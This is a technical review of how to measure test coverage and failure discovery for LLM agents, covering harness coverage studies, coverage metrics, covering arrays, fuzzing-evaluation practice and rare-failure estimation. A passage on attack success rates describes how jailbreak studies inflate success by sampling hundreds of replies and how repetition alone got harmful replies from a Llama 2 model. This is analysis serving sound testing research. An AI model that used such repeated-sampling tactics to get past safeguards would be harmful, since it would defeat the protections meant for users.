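Testers can count the branches in an agent's code, but they have to make up the size of any other set they measure coverage against. These branches are in the harness, the ordinary software that sends text to the model, reads its replies and runs its tools. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much of the harness developers' own tests cover in ten popular open-source agents. It focuses on code that depends on the model's output, such as a branch that checks whether a reply contains a tool call. On average, this code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches.

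Developers' tests covered 41% of model-dependent branches, compared with 37% of all branches in the codebases. They covered 44% of model-dependent lines, compared with 49% of all lines. Coverage of model-dependent code is low in absolute terms, which supports Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that it gets limited attention, but it is close to coverage of the codebases as a whole.

They then drew 700 decision points from this code at random and classified them. The tests had taken every possible outcome at 26% of the decision points, some of the outcomes at 25%, and none at 50%. Full coverage varied a great deal by type:

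| Type of decision point | Share with every outcome tested |
|---|---|
| Policy guards (may the agent do this?) | 50.0% |
| Checks on the tool calls a model proposes | 43.4% |
| Checks on the agent's context state | 21.7% |
| Checks on observation feedback, such as tool results | 20.6% |
| Checks on generated content | 17.7% |

The figure for policy guards comes from only 30 decision points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The top row, policy guards, overlaps with the other four because it groups decision points by the kind of check, while the others group them by the kind of value examined.

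Xiong and colleagues suggest that developers test what they can easily control. A test can make a policy function return "allowed" or "denied" directly, and a tool call follows a fixed format. Generated text is open-ended, while tool results and context state depend on what happened earlier in the run. Systematic context perturbation changes these harder-to-control parts. A truncated tool result or an outdated note could send the program down branches that the existing tests never reach.

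The tests in all ten projects rely heavily on fake models with scripted replies. Full branch coverage with a fake model would show that the harness had processed every kind of reply at least once, but not which reply a real model gives the sick customer.

A test can also run a branch without detecting a fault in it. It might, for instance, give the harness a reservation without a cabin field and check only that the program does not crash. When Xiong and colleagues planted faults in the model-dependent code, the tests caught 34% of them on average. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the fault. The tests therefore missed more than two in five of the faults they reached.

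The best-tested agent, Kimi Code, has reusable helpers that build valid fake replies, tool results and sequences of events. Its tests covered 83% of the model-dependent branches and caught 71% of the planted faults. For RD-Agent, the figures were 7% and 4%. Xiong and colleagues also built a generator that uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code and gives the model information about what each component requires. Its tests detected 43 of 250 known bugs from the projects' histories, compared with two for the best rival, and exposed 88 previously unknown bugs. Targeting uncovered branches therefore helps find bugs, though these tests missed most of the known ones.

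### AgentAssay's five measures

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, published in March, proposes five measures that look beyond code:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools called / tools available |
| Paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tools seen / estimated number of possible sequences |
| States | 1 − exp(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct abstract states seen |
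| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried / all listed extremes |
| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support |

The overall score is their geometric mean:

`overall = (tools × paths × states × boundaries × models)^(1/5)`

A geometric mean punishes imbalance. If any measure is zero, the overall score is zero too.

Path coverage is the number of distinct paths seen in testing divided by the total number of paths, which has to be estimated. One of Bhardwaj's two methods for estimating it comes from ecology, where it is used to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If tests have produced d distinct paths, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). Suppose the airline assistant has taken 40 distinct paths, 20 of them once and 10 of them twice. The estimated total is 40 + 400/20, or 60, and coverage is 67%. If the next run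 takes a new path, the estimate rises to 63 and coverage falls to 65%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall in this way. The fall is a sensible warning that more paths remain, but it will keep happening if the agent varies its route at random.

The state measure has a more serious problem, because it contains no total at all. Bhardwaj sets the constant λ to the number of abstract states expected for that kind of agent, estimated from early test runs. A suite that has reached 50 states can then get very different scores:

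| Value of λ | State coverage |
|---|---|
| 20 | 92% |
| 50 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |

Even a suite that reaches exactly the expected number of states scores 63%. Bhardwaj concedes that calibrating λ is circular, since the measure depends on a number that only testing can supply. Narrow early runs would produce a low estimate of λ, which raises the score, so a tester who explored little at the start could report higher coverage than one who explored widely.

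Taking the mean hides some of this. Suppose the assistant has called every tool, has 67% path coverage, has met half of the boundaries and has run on one of three models. Raising λ from 20 to 200 lowers the overall score from 63% to 48%, even though the tests haven't changed. It is also unclear what the 63% is a percentage of, because the five parts count different things. The separate measures are more useful because a tester who sees a low figure for tools or models knows what to add.

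Bhardwaj also states that higher coverage correlates with finding more faults, and cites an experiment as confirmation. That experiment recorded the tokens, cost and speed of 5,250 runs, but the results include no comparison of coverage with faults found. A later experiment could not have tested the link either, because the agents passed every task. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. For now the link is an assumption, and two suites with equal coverage may find different numbers of failures.

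### Rules in a skill

An agent's skills offer a more natural denominator, because someone has already written down what the agent should do. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, June 2026) turns each testable instruction into a rule of the form "when this condition holds, the agent shall do that". A language model proposes the rules, and people correct them. For the airline, one rule would be "when changing a booking, the agent shall first get an explicit 'yes'".

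A run covers a rule if the rule's condition arises, whether or not the agent then obeys the rule. For example, if an assistant must ask before changing a booking, a run covers that rule only if the assistant changes one. If it does so without asking, the run still covers the rule, but the assistant has failed it.

Tan and colleagues extracted 4,283 rules from 202 skills and measured how many were covered when five combinations of agent and model attempted 87 tasks, with three runs per task. Average coverage ranged from 38.66% to 45.51% of the rules across the combinations. More than half of the rules therefore went untested, even though each skill belonged to a task in the benchmark. Success on the tasks did not predict coverage well. The combination with the lowest success rate (33%) covered 44% of the rules, while one that succeeded on 53% of tasks covered 39%.

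A language model decided which rules each run had covered. It agreed with human labels on 88.58% of 359 sampled cases, all from one of the five combinations, compared with 98.05% agreement between two people. The highest and lowest coverage differ by seven points, which is less than the model's rate of disagreement with the human labels, so the ranking of the combinations is uncertain, though the finding that coverage is low is more reliable.

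Within every combination, successful runs covered more rules than failed ones, by about 10 percentage points on average. Failed runs reportedly covered 42% to 48% of the rules and successful runs 50% to 61%, yet one combination's overall coverage is 38.66%, below both ranges. The overall figures must have been averaged differently from those for failed and successful runs, so the published levels need to be compared with care.

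Rule coverage can also miss serious violations. Suppose the assistant must refuse changes to basic economy tickets, but it changes a flight on one without looking up the cabin. The judge is given only the record of the run, which doesn't show that the ticket was basic economy, so it could mark the rule as uncovered even though the assistant broke it. A tester who set the ticket's cabin in the database can add that fact to the record.

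*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) uses a model's attention, the internal weights that link parts of a text, to estimate which of a prompt's requirements a test suite covers. Tests guided by this measure found over 30% more faults than tests guided by code coverage. The faults were in code that models wrote from the prompt, so the result does not directly apply to agents that act through tools.

### Covering arrays

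Once a tester has listed the factors and their values, the total number of combinations is known exactly, but there are usually far too many to run. A covering array is a smaller set of tests that includes every combination of values for every set of t factors. With t = 2, it includes every pair of values from any two factors.

The sick customer's three factors have twelve combinations. These six runs contain every pair:

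| Run | Cabin | Age of booking | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic economy | Under 24 hours | No |
| 2 | Basic economy | Over 24 hours | Yes |
| 3 | Economy | Under 24 hours | Yes |
| 4 | Economy | Over 24 hours | No |
| 5 | Business | Under 24 hours | No |
| 6 | Business | Over 24 hours | Yes |

Covering every pair takes at least six runs, because cabin and age have 3 × 2 pairs of values and each run contains only one of them. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that an array needs at least as many runs as the product of the numbers of values for the t factors with the most values. It may need more. For example, covering all pairs for four two-valued factors takes five runs, although the product is four. Qin and colleagues count only valid combinations, so a tester would first remove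 cases such as a new booking for a flight that has already left.

The six runs cover every pair of values but not every combination of three. The assistant that always cancels basic economy tickets would pass all six, because none of them includes a basic economy ticket that is both old and uninsured.

A test suite can also miss failures because of how the tester divides a continuous factor. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that such factors need a finite set of values. In this example, booking age has two values. If the "under 24 hours" booking is always two hours old, the array will not expose an assistant that miscalculates time zones and fails only near the 24-hour limit.

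### A design with twelve factors

The saving grows with the number of factors. Take a design with 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 8, 5, 5, 6, 2, 8 and 8 values, the numbers in the AISI experiment. Multiplying them gives 7,372,800 combinations. Each run contains 66 pairs of values and 220 triples, so a few runs cover a lot:

| What to cover | How many exist | Runs needed, at least | Average share covered by 300 random runs |
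|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of values | 1,251 | 64 | 99.8% |
| Triples of values | 17,367 | 512 | 85% |
| Full combinations | 7,372,800 | 7,372,800 | 0.004% |

The lower limits are 8 × 8 for pairs and 8 × 8 × 8 for triples.

With 300 runs, random sampling covers pairs of values nearly as well as a covering array does. If every value is equally likely, a given pair of values from two eight-level factors appears in a run with probability 1/64, so the chance that all 300 runs miss it is (1 − 1/64)³⁰⁰, or about 1%. A covering array for pairs therefore adds little coverage, though it may need only about a fifth as many runs. A given triple of values from three eight-level factors has a chance of (1 − 1/512)³⁰⁰, or about 56%, of never appearing in 300 random runs, and no array can cover all triples in that many runs.

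The factors with the most values set these lower limits, even if they barely affect behaviour. Two of the three factors with eight values are the date and the label around the model's reasoning, and the label made very little difference to behaviour. Cutting both to two values would reduce the limit for triples from 512 to 240 (8 × 6 × 5). The tester would cover fewer dates and labels but could use any saved runs for repeats.

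### Whether a few factors are enough

Covering arrays rest on the assumption that most faults are triggered by only a few factors acting together, and there is good evidence for this in ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most failures and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, no failure involving more than six factors has been found. Qin and colleagues cite studies in which testing all pairs of values could detect over 70% of faults and testing all triples about 90%. In their own study of eight software projects, the share of value combinations that a suite covered was a valid predictor of how many faults it detected.

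It is less clear that an agent's failures depend on only a few details. A bug in a program often occurs under an explicit condition on a few variables, such as an altitude of zero and a volume below 2.2 in NIST's example. A language model chooses its next step based on the whole context, and no such condition limits how many details a failure can depend on.

Tests on simpler models give some support for predicting the effect of many changes from tests of a few. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested classifiers on four image tasks and one language task under combinations of changes such as blur and brightness. If changes acted independently, their effects would multiply, so a classifier that stays correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs under three separate changes would stay correct on about 50% under all three. Because changes often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a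 second model on results with one or two changes and used it to predict results with three or four. Its predictions of aggregate accuracy were off by less than 7%. This suggests few large surprises on average, but an average can hide a rare combination that always fails.

The closest test on language models is a small one by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), reported in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. They reordered the four options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, using six of the 24 possible orders, chosen so that any three options appear in every possible order. They flagged a question if any new order changed the model's answer. Across eight subjects, they flagged between 21% of questions (marketing) and 98% (algebra).

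The study also ran all 23 alternatives to the original order on four of the subjects. The six chosen orders flagged 78% to 100% of the questions that the full set flagged. Testing six orders takes far fewer runs than testing 23, but six random orders might have done about as well. Six orders picked at random have an 88% chance of catching a question whose answer changes under 6 of the 23 orders. The study did not compare the chosen orders with random ones, so the result cannot be credited to the design of the array. It also tested only answers to single questions, without tools or multiple steps.

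Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention an earlier use of combinatorial testing that treats each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as the values, then tests all pairs of values from different words. This makes it possible to measure how much of the possible wording a test suite covers, though only for the sentences that those synonyms can form.

The model did not always give the same answer to the same order. A standard covering array needs each combination to appear only once, because a program that fails on a combination will fail on it every time. In a 64-run array for the twelve-factor design, each pair of eight-level values occurs exactly once. If an agent fails in 20% of runs with a particular pair, the array has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Running the array 11 times would raise the chance of seeing the failure at least once to 91%, but would take 704 runs.

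## How to tell whether a wider space finds more failures

With a fixed number of runs, testing new kinds of change leaves fewer runs for the kinds already in the suite. A tester can therefore find fewer failures in a wider perturbation space, even if it contains more of them.

Someone who asks whether a wider space finds more failures may want to know how many failure modes the space contains, how many a campaign will find on a given budget, or how often the agent will fail in use. A failure mode is a class of failures that the tester counts as one under a stated rule. Böhme similarly distinguishes an ordinary fuzzer's effectiveness, the number of distinct behaviours within its search space, from its efficiency, the number it discovers per input.

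A wider space that includes every test case in the narrower one contains at least as many failure modes. But context tests that keep one fixed wording leave out the reworded requests, so they cover a different space rather than a wider one. How many failure modes a test campaign finds depends on its budget and on how often each mode occurs.

### What 300 runs can find

Suppose rewording the sick customer's request exposes one failure mode in 1% of the reworded runs. The chance of seeing a failure mode with rate p at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 runs, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95.

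Now suppose the tester gives half of the runs to context tests, whose only failure mode occurs in 0.1% of runs. The expected number of modes found is the sum of the two chances:

`(1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) + (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰) = 0.78 + 0.14 = 0.92`

The space now contains two modes instead of one, but the tester finds slightly fewer on average. If the context tests also hold a separate 1% mode, they add another 0.78, and the total rises to 1.70. The comparison also depends on the budget:

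| Runs | Prompt tests only | Half context tests, with a 0.1% mode | Half context tests, with a 0.1% mode and a 1% mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.38 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 2.78 |

When the context tests can find only the 0.1% mode, the divided budget overtakes the prompt tests at about 330 runs. By then the prompt tests have almost certainly found their one mode, so further rewordings add almost nothing.

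An unequal division of runs can find more modes than an equal one. With 300 runs, about 236 prompt tests and 64 context tests would find 0.97 modes on average, slightly more than prompt tests alone. But a tester doesn't know the rates in advance, so one reasonable approach is to give each kind of change a small share of the runs at first, then give more to whichever kind still produces new modes.

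### A fair comparison

Researchers who compare ordinary fuzzers have met most of these difficulties already. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. They then spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time on experiments, mainly with the fuzzer AFL and an improved version called AFLFast, and showed that such problems can lead to wrong conclusions. Adapted to agents, a fair comparison of a narrow and a wide space would go as follows:

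1. Set one budget in tokens or money, and charge each method for its set-up.
2. Give both methods the same seeds and the same oracle.
3. Write down the rule for grouping failures into modes before the first run.
4. Spend the same budget on rerunning the unchanged tasks.
5. Repeat each whole campaign at least ten times, with new random choices.
6. Plot the number of modes found against the amount spent, and list the modes that only one method found.

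Set-up time is easy to overlook. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and found four in which the new fuzzer got extra time for preparatory work. In another paper, each fuzzer got the same number of executions instead of the same amount of time, which favoured slow fuzzers.

For agents, context tests usually cost more to prepare, because someone has to build the software that alters tool results and work out the right outcome for every database state. Suppose a run costs $2 and the budget is $600. If this preparation costs $200, only 200 runs remain, and the expected number of modes falls from 1.70 to 1.36. That is still well above 0.95, but without the extra 1% mode the expected number falls from 0.92 to 0.73. A tester who plans to reuse the software can report the result with and without the set-up cost. Prompt tests also have preparation costs, such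 as checking that each rewording keeps the meaning.

If timeouts make the agent repeat its calls, 150 context tests can also use more tokens than 150 rewordings.

### Seeds and oracles

The choice of seeds can reverse a result. Klees and colleagues ran the fuzzer AFL on the video program FFmpeg, with and without AFL's coverage feedback. With an empty file as the seed, AFL found a median of 382.5 crashes in 24 hours with feedback and none without it. With a valid video as the seed, it found 102 with feedback and 5,000 without it.

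Unequal seeds, the files a fuzzer starts from, are worse still. In one published comparison, Schloegel and colleagues found 58 seeds in the new fuzzer's folder and 39 in its rival's. Before any fuzzing, the larger set reached 814 edges in the code, compared with 218 for the smaller one. The new fuzzer's developers replied that they had used the same seeds for all fuzzers in the original evaluation but had not kept them.

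In an agent test, both methods should start from the same tasks, such as the 26 sound airline tasks, and use the same oracle. The tester should check the oracle's error rate separately for each method, because a judge may raise more false alarms when a transcript contains a visible fault.

Even with equal seeds, a tester can credit the wrong part of a method for its results. Schloegel and colleagues retested DARWIN, a fuzzer that learns which kinds of edit to favour, and found no significant difference in code coverage when they replaced the learned preferences with random ones. Similarly, if the wide suite follows a stated design and the narrow one is random, the tester should add a random version of the wide suite to separate the effect of width from the effect of the design.

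### Counting failures once

A fuzzer's count of "unique" crashes can be much higher than the number of bugs it found. The fuzzer AFL treats a crash as unique if its path through the code differs in certain ways from those of earlier crashes. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 such crashes in `cxxfilt`, a small program that decodes names in compiled C++ code, and ran each one on later versions of the program to see which bug fix removed it. Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the crashes. AFLFast had found far more unique crashes than AFL, but its lead in bugs was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

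Another common method groups crashes by the last few functions the program called. It produced 595 groups for the nine bugs. About 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have thrown away the only evidence of a bug.

Agent failures are harder to group because agents have no functions or code paths to compare. Suppose the airline assistant wrongly moves a basic economy ticket in three tests. In the first, the tool result lacks the cabin field. In the second, an old note gives the wrong cabin, and in the third, the customer claims to have an economy ticket. These are three modes if we group them by what the tester changed, two of them found by the context tests, but only one mode, found by both methods, if we group them by what the assistant did.

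Grouping failures by what the tester changed is circular, because it almost guarantees that the suite with more operators will appear to find more kinds of failure. Grouping them by the assistant's action is fairer, but it may merge failures that need different fixes.

Klees and colleagues treat two crashes as the same bug if one minimal fix removes both. A tester could try something similar by adding an instruction to look up the cabin before every change, then rerunning the three failing cases several times each. If the instruction fixes all three, the tester has good reason to count them as one failure mode. The instruction might instead have made the agent more cautious in general, so the result isn't proof. The procedure also takes many reruns, so it is more practical to check only a sample of failures this way.

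### Repeating whole campaigns

A single run of each method can easily make the worse one look better. When Klees and colleagues tested the program `nm`, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. But over 30 runs of each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

Agent campaigns with few failures are at least as unreliable. In the 300-run example, prompt tests find 0.95 modes on average and the divided budget finds 0.92. If a tester ran one campaign of each kind, they would tie 68% of the time, the prompt tests would find more modes 18% of the time, and the divided budget would find more 14% of the time. The tester would need about 2,400 campaigns of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten of each would usually be enough to detect the difference between 0.95 and 1.70.

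With only three campaigns per method, the test that fuzzing researchers use most cannot reach the usual 5% significance level, however large the gap between the methods, because it considers only the order of the results. Six results, three from each method, can fall in 20 different orders, and one method comes out entirely ahead in two of them, so this happens by chance 10% of the time. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten trials and a test based on resampling the results. They found that 63% of the papers they reviewed had used no statistical test.

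### Discovery curves

The method that finds more crashes can also change during a campaign. In another experiment on `nm`, with three existing files as seeds, AFLFast had found a median of four crashes after six hours, and AFL a median of zero. After 24 hours, the medians were eight for AFLFast and 14 for AFL. Both differences were statistically significant, so Klees and colleagues recommend plotting results over time. The table of 100 to 3,000 runs shows the same kind of reversal for agents.

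Such curves are scarce for language models. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that existing lists of model errors give only the final number of error types in a collection of failures, not how many appear in samples of increasing size. If a method doesn't adapt to earlier results, a tester can measure this from one large set of recorded runs by drawing random subsets of 100, 200 and 300 runs and counting the error types in each. This doesn't work for a fuzzer that adapts, because its later runs depend on its earlier ones.

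Comparing totals can also miss what a method adds. If prompt tests find failure modes A, B, C and D while context tests find C, D and E, the prompt tests have the higher total, but dropping the context tests would lose E. Before crediting E to the context tests, the tester has to rule out luck. If both methods trigger a mode in 0.2% of runs and each gets one campaign of 300 runs, exactly one of them will find that mode about half the time. Pooling ten campaigns per method solves most of this problem, because each method then has a 99.8% chance of finding the mode.

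### At least one success in many tries

Studies of attacks on language models usually report an attack success rate, the share of goals the attacker achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless because the rates measure different things. A comparison is meaningful only if the quantities are comparable and each study measures its own quantity accurately.

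One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method. The new method got 392 replies to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The rival method got one reply. If a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of 392 replies is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. With 100 replies, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so the same system can have a failure rate of 1% or 63%, depending on whether each request gets one try or 100.

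The same applies to the results for agents. VeriGrey's 70.7%, for example, is the share of planted tasks that succeeded at least once in a campaign of up to 100 runs. A single attempt would succeed much less often.

An average alone is not enough to convert one kind of rate into the other. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks 100 times each and fails in 1% of all runs. It will fail at least once on about 63 tasks if every run has the same 1% chance of failure, but on only one task if it always fails that task and never fails the others. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The success rate for one try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

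Repetition alone is a strong baseline for perturbation tests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from trying many times.

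A comparison of narrow and wide spaces needs reruns of the unchanged tasks. If a failure mode appears in 1% of runs, and 300 reruns expose it as often as 300 rewordings do, rewording has added nothing. Likewise, changing the context has added nothing if the agent fails no more often than it does on the original task.

### Estimating what remains unseen

A campaign's record also contains evidence about what it has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which Böhme brought from ecology to fuzzing, gives the probability that the next run will show something new:

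`chance of a new mode = modes seen exactly once / number of runs`

Suppose 300 runs of the airline assistant produced 12 failures in six modes. Three modes occurred once, and the others occurred two, three and four times. The estimated chance that the next run reveals a new mode is 3/300, or 1%, so the tester can expect to need about 100 more runs to find one.

This works because each run can be treated as if it came after the other 299. It would then have revealed a new failure mode only if none of the others showed that mode, which is true of three of the 300 runs.

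In Böhme's main example, a "species" is a path that inputs take through an image library, together with whether the program crashed. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had seen 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of 7 in a million that the next input will reveal a new species. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had seen 95 paths exactly once, and the estimate fell to 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program, so a crash would count as a new species, and the estimated chance that the next input causes one is no higher than these figures.

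For agents, that limit holds only if the tester defines a species partly by the oracle's verdict, because a correct run and a run that violates policy can have the same tool sequence.

The estimate also applies only to the tester's own perturbation space. Böhme notes that such claims cover only the inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and operators. If rewordings have stopped producing new failure modes, truncated tool results may still produce some, which is a good reason to use the remaining runs to test them. A tester can compute the estimate separately for each kind of change and favour the kind with the highest value.

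### Small samples

Agent campaigns are thousands of times smaller than the fuzzing campaigns in which researchers use these estimates. With 300 runs, the estimate changes in steps of about 0.33 percentage points, and one extra failure can move it a full step. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) calls such estimates fragile. In one of its examples, a language model answered the same question 15 times and gave six different answers, three of them only once. The estimate was therefore 3/15, or 0.20, close to the assumed true value of 0.21. If one of those three answers had come up twice, in place of a repeat of the most common answer, the estimate would have been 2/15, or 0.13.

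A proposed correction moves the estimate towards one half, and does so more strongly when more of the evidence comes from answers seen only once. Here it changed the estimate only from 0.200 to 0.204. The correction can make estimates steadier, but it can't replace the missing observations.

Estimates of the total number of failure modes are even less certain. AgentAssay estimates the total number of paths with a borrowed formula that uses the numbers of items seen once and twice. The formula gives about 6,370 paths when applied to Böhme's figures after 12 hours of fuzzing. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was nearly a thousand paths too high, so a few hundred agent runs are a weak basis for estimating how many failure modes a space contains.

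### Searches that change as they learn

Good-Turing assumes that every run is an independent draw from the same source. A fuzzer with feedback breaks this assumption because it saves promising variants and builds on them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. The chance of discovering a particular error rises during the campaign, so an estimate based on earlier runs can be too low. For example, a failure mode may occur in 0.1% of runs that start from the original requests but in 5% of runs that start from a variant the fuzzer has just saved. Almost all the recorded runs took place before the fuzzer saved that variant.

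Keeping successful attacks can lower the estimate in another way. A fuzzer that finds a failure and then mutates the text that caused it will probably trigger the same failure again soon. That failure mode then no longer counts as seen only once, so the estimate falls, even though the repeat gives no information about other modes.

In tests of six programs totaling 8.2 months, Böhme found that the bias shrank as AFL generated more inputs. Böhme and colleagues later developed estimators to correct for it. A simpler option for an agent tester with a few hundred runs is to reserve some of them for random draws from the whole space, without feedback, and compute the estimate from those alone.

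Good-Turing can also overestimate the remaining risk. Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that it does so substantially for code coverage, partly because it ignores dependencies between pieces of code. One input that enters a new function may execute ten new branches, and the formula counts them as ten discoveries. An agent run that goes badly wrong could likewise break three rules, each for the first time. A tester can reduce this problem by counting the runs that contain something seen in no other run, so that each of these runs counts only once.

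### From finding a failure to knowing its rate

A campaign that finds ten failure modes may have found ten that customers will almost never meet. To estimate how often the agent will fail in use, the tester has to weight each situation by how common it is:

`failure rate in use = sum over situations of (share of customers × failure rate)`

Suppose the assistant fails in 10% of runs with basic economy tickets that are more than 24 hours old and uninsured, and never fails with other tickets. If the tester runs all twelve combinations of cabin, booking age and insurance equally often, the suite's failure rate is 0.8%. The failure rate in use is 0.02% if one in 500 customers who ask for a change has such a ticket, and 3% if 30% of them do. The tester can calculate this with a stated design because it gives a failure rate for each combination, but the share of customers with each combination has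 to come from the airline's records.

Those records may also contain situations that the tests barely covered. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing reasoning from situations that never appear in the data to those that appear too rarely to judge reliably.

Testing for rare failures takes many runs, even in one fixed situation. If 300 runs produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Those runs would cost about $18,000 at 61 cents each, the cost of a retail task on τ-bench in 2024. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that a sample that is much too small nearly always contains no failures, so it cannot distinguish a rate of one in ten billion from one ten billion times lower.

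Importance sampling is one way around this. The tester samples from an altered version of the system that fails much more often, then corrects for the alteration. If a run has probability p under the original system and q under the altered one, each failing run counts as p/q instead of 1. Suppose the altered system fails in 20% of runs, and the original is 50,000 times less likely to produce each of those failing runs. The estimated failure rate for the original is 0.2/50,000, or four in a million.

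Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the altered version by adjusting the model's weights. They stress that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Their method keeps the input fixed and estimates how often random variation in the model's output leads to a chosen event. Wu and Hilton instead vary the input to a model that always gives the same output for the same input. An agent in use faces variation in both inputs and outputs, along with changes in its environment.

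Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even after counting the training of the altered model. On the smaller of their two models, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events this rare typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That margin is wide, but plain sampling with 128 runs would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

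The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The method also needs access to the weights, which testers of most commercial models do not have. If one of the common ways of failing is rare in the altered model, most estimates will miss it and be too low.

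## Experiments that compare narrow and wide perturbation

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, a study of agents that answer questions from long-term memory, makes the most direct comparison of a narrow and a wide perturbation space. A team at Binghamton University and Pennsylvania State University built U-Fuzz, a fuzzer with three versions that change the question, the stored memory, or both. They gave each version the same number of runs.

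### How U-Fuzz works

The seeds come from two benchmarks of long conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S. The team fed each conversation to a memory system, saved the memory at several points, and paired each saved memory with questions about it. Six operators produce the variants:

| What changes | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Question: same meaning | "What are Melanie's pets' names?" becomes "What are the names of Melanie's pets?" | The answer stays the same |
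| Question: new target | A question about the date of a museum visit now asks about a pottery workshop | The agent gives the date of the workshop |
| Question: no answer in memory | A question about a project's owner now asks for its budget code, which nobody has mentioned | The agent says it doesn't know |
| Memory: update | The user now plays tennis every other week instead of every week | The agent gives the new frequency |
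| Memory: deletion | The tester deletes the record of what Caroline researched | The agent no longer gives the old answer |
| Memory: unrelated change | The tester adds a fact about Caroline | Answers about Melanie stay the same |

The first of U-Fuzz's three question operators rewords a question, while the other two change what the user wants to know, so together they cover more than an ordinary paraphrasing fuzzer would. Of the three, switching the target contributed most to the failures found.

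The loop runs as follows:

1. List every valid combination of seed, operator and target, and try each one before making extra variants. This keeps the mutation-obligation ratio high.
2. Write a variant and check it before running it. For a question, software extracts the person, the attribute and the time period from both versions and compares them. For a memory change, it inspects the stored record or the memory system's log.
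3. Run the original and the variant on separate copies of the saved memory, so that neither run can affect the other.
4. Record whether the variant exposed a failure, but hide the result from the search.
5. Keep the variant as a seed if it retrieved a memory entry that no earlier run in the round had reached, or produced a new ranked list of entries.

Unlike GPTFuzzer, U-Fuzz therefore does not favour variants that have already exposed a failure.

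When several variants compete for the remaining runs, U-Fuzz scores them. For a reworded question, the score is:

`score = (share of retrieved entries that are new + 1 if the ranked list is new + change in ranking) / 3`

For all other variants, it drops the last term and divides by 2. Suppose a memory update and a rewording each retrieve five entries in a new order, and one of the five entries is new. The memory update scores (0.2 + 1) / 2, or 0.6. If the rewording also changes the ranking by 0.3, it scores (0.2 + 1 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.5, so the memory update comes first in the search.

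### Equal runs, more failures

The team tested four memory systems, with 8,000 runs per campaign on LoCoMo and 4,000 on LongMemEval-S. The table gives the average number of unique failures over three campaigns. The last column shows a baseline that favours variants only for reaching new memory entries.

| Benchmark and memory system | Questions only | Memory only | Both | Coverage-guided baseline |
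|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Mem0 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 45.3 | 27.7 |
| LoCoMo, A-Mem | 57.0 | 48.3 | 73.3 | 31.3 |
| LoCoMo, Graphiti | 39.7 | 51.3 | 62.0 | 30.3 |
| LoCoMo, MemOS | 41.3 | 27.3 | 53.7 | 30.0 |
| LongMemEval-S, Mem0 | 31.3 | 28.7 | 40.3 | 25.0 |
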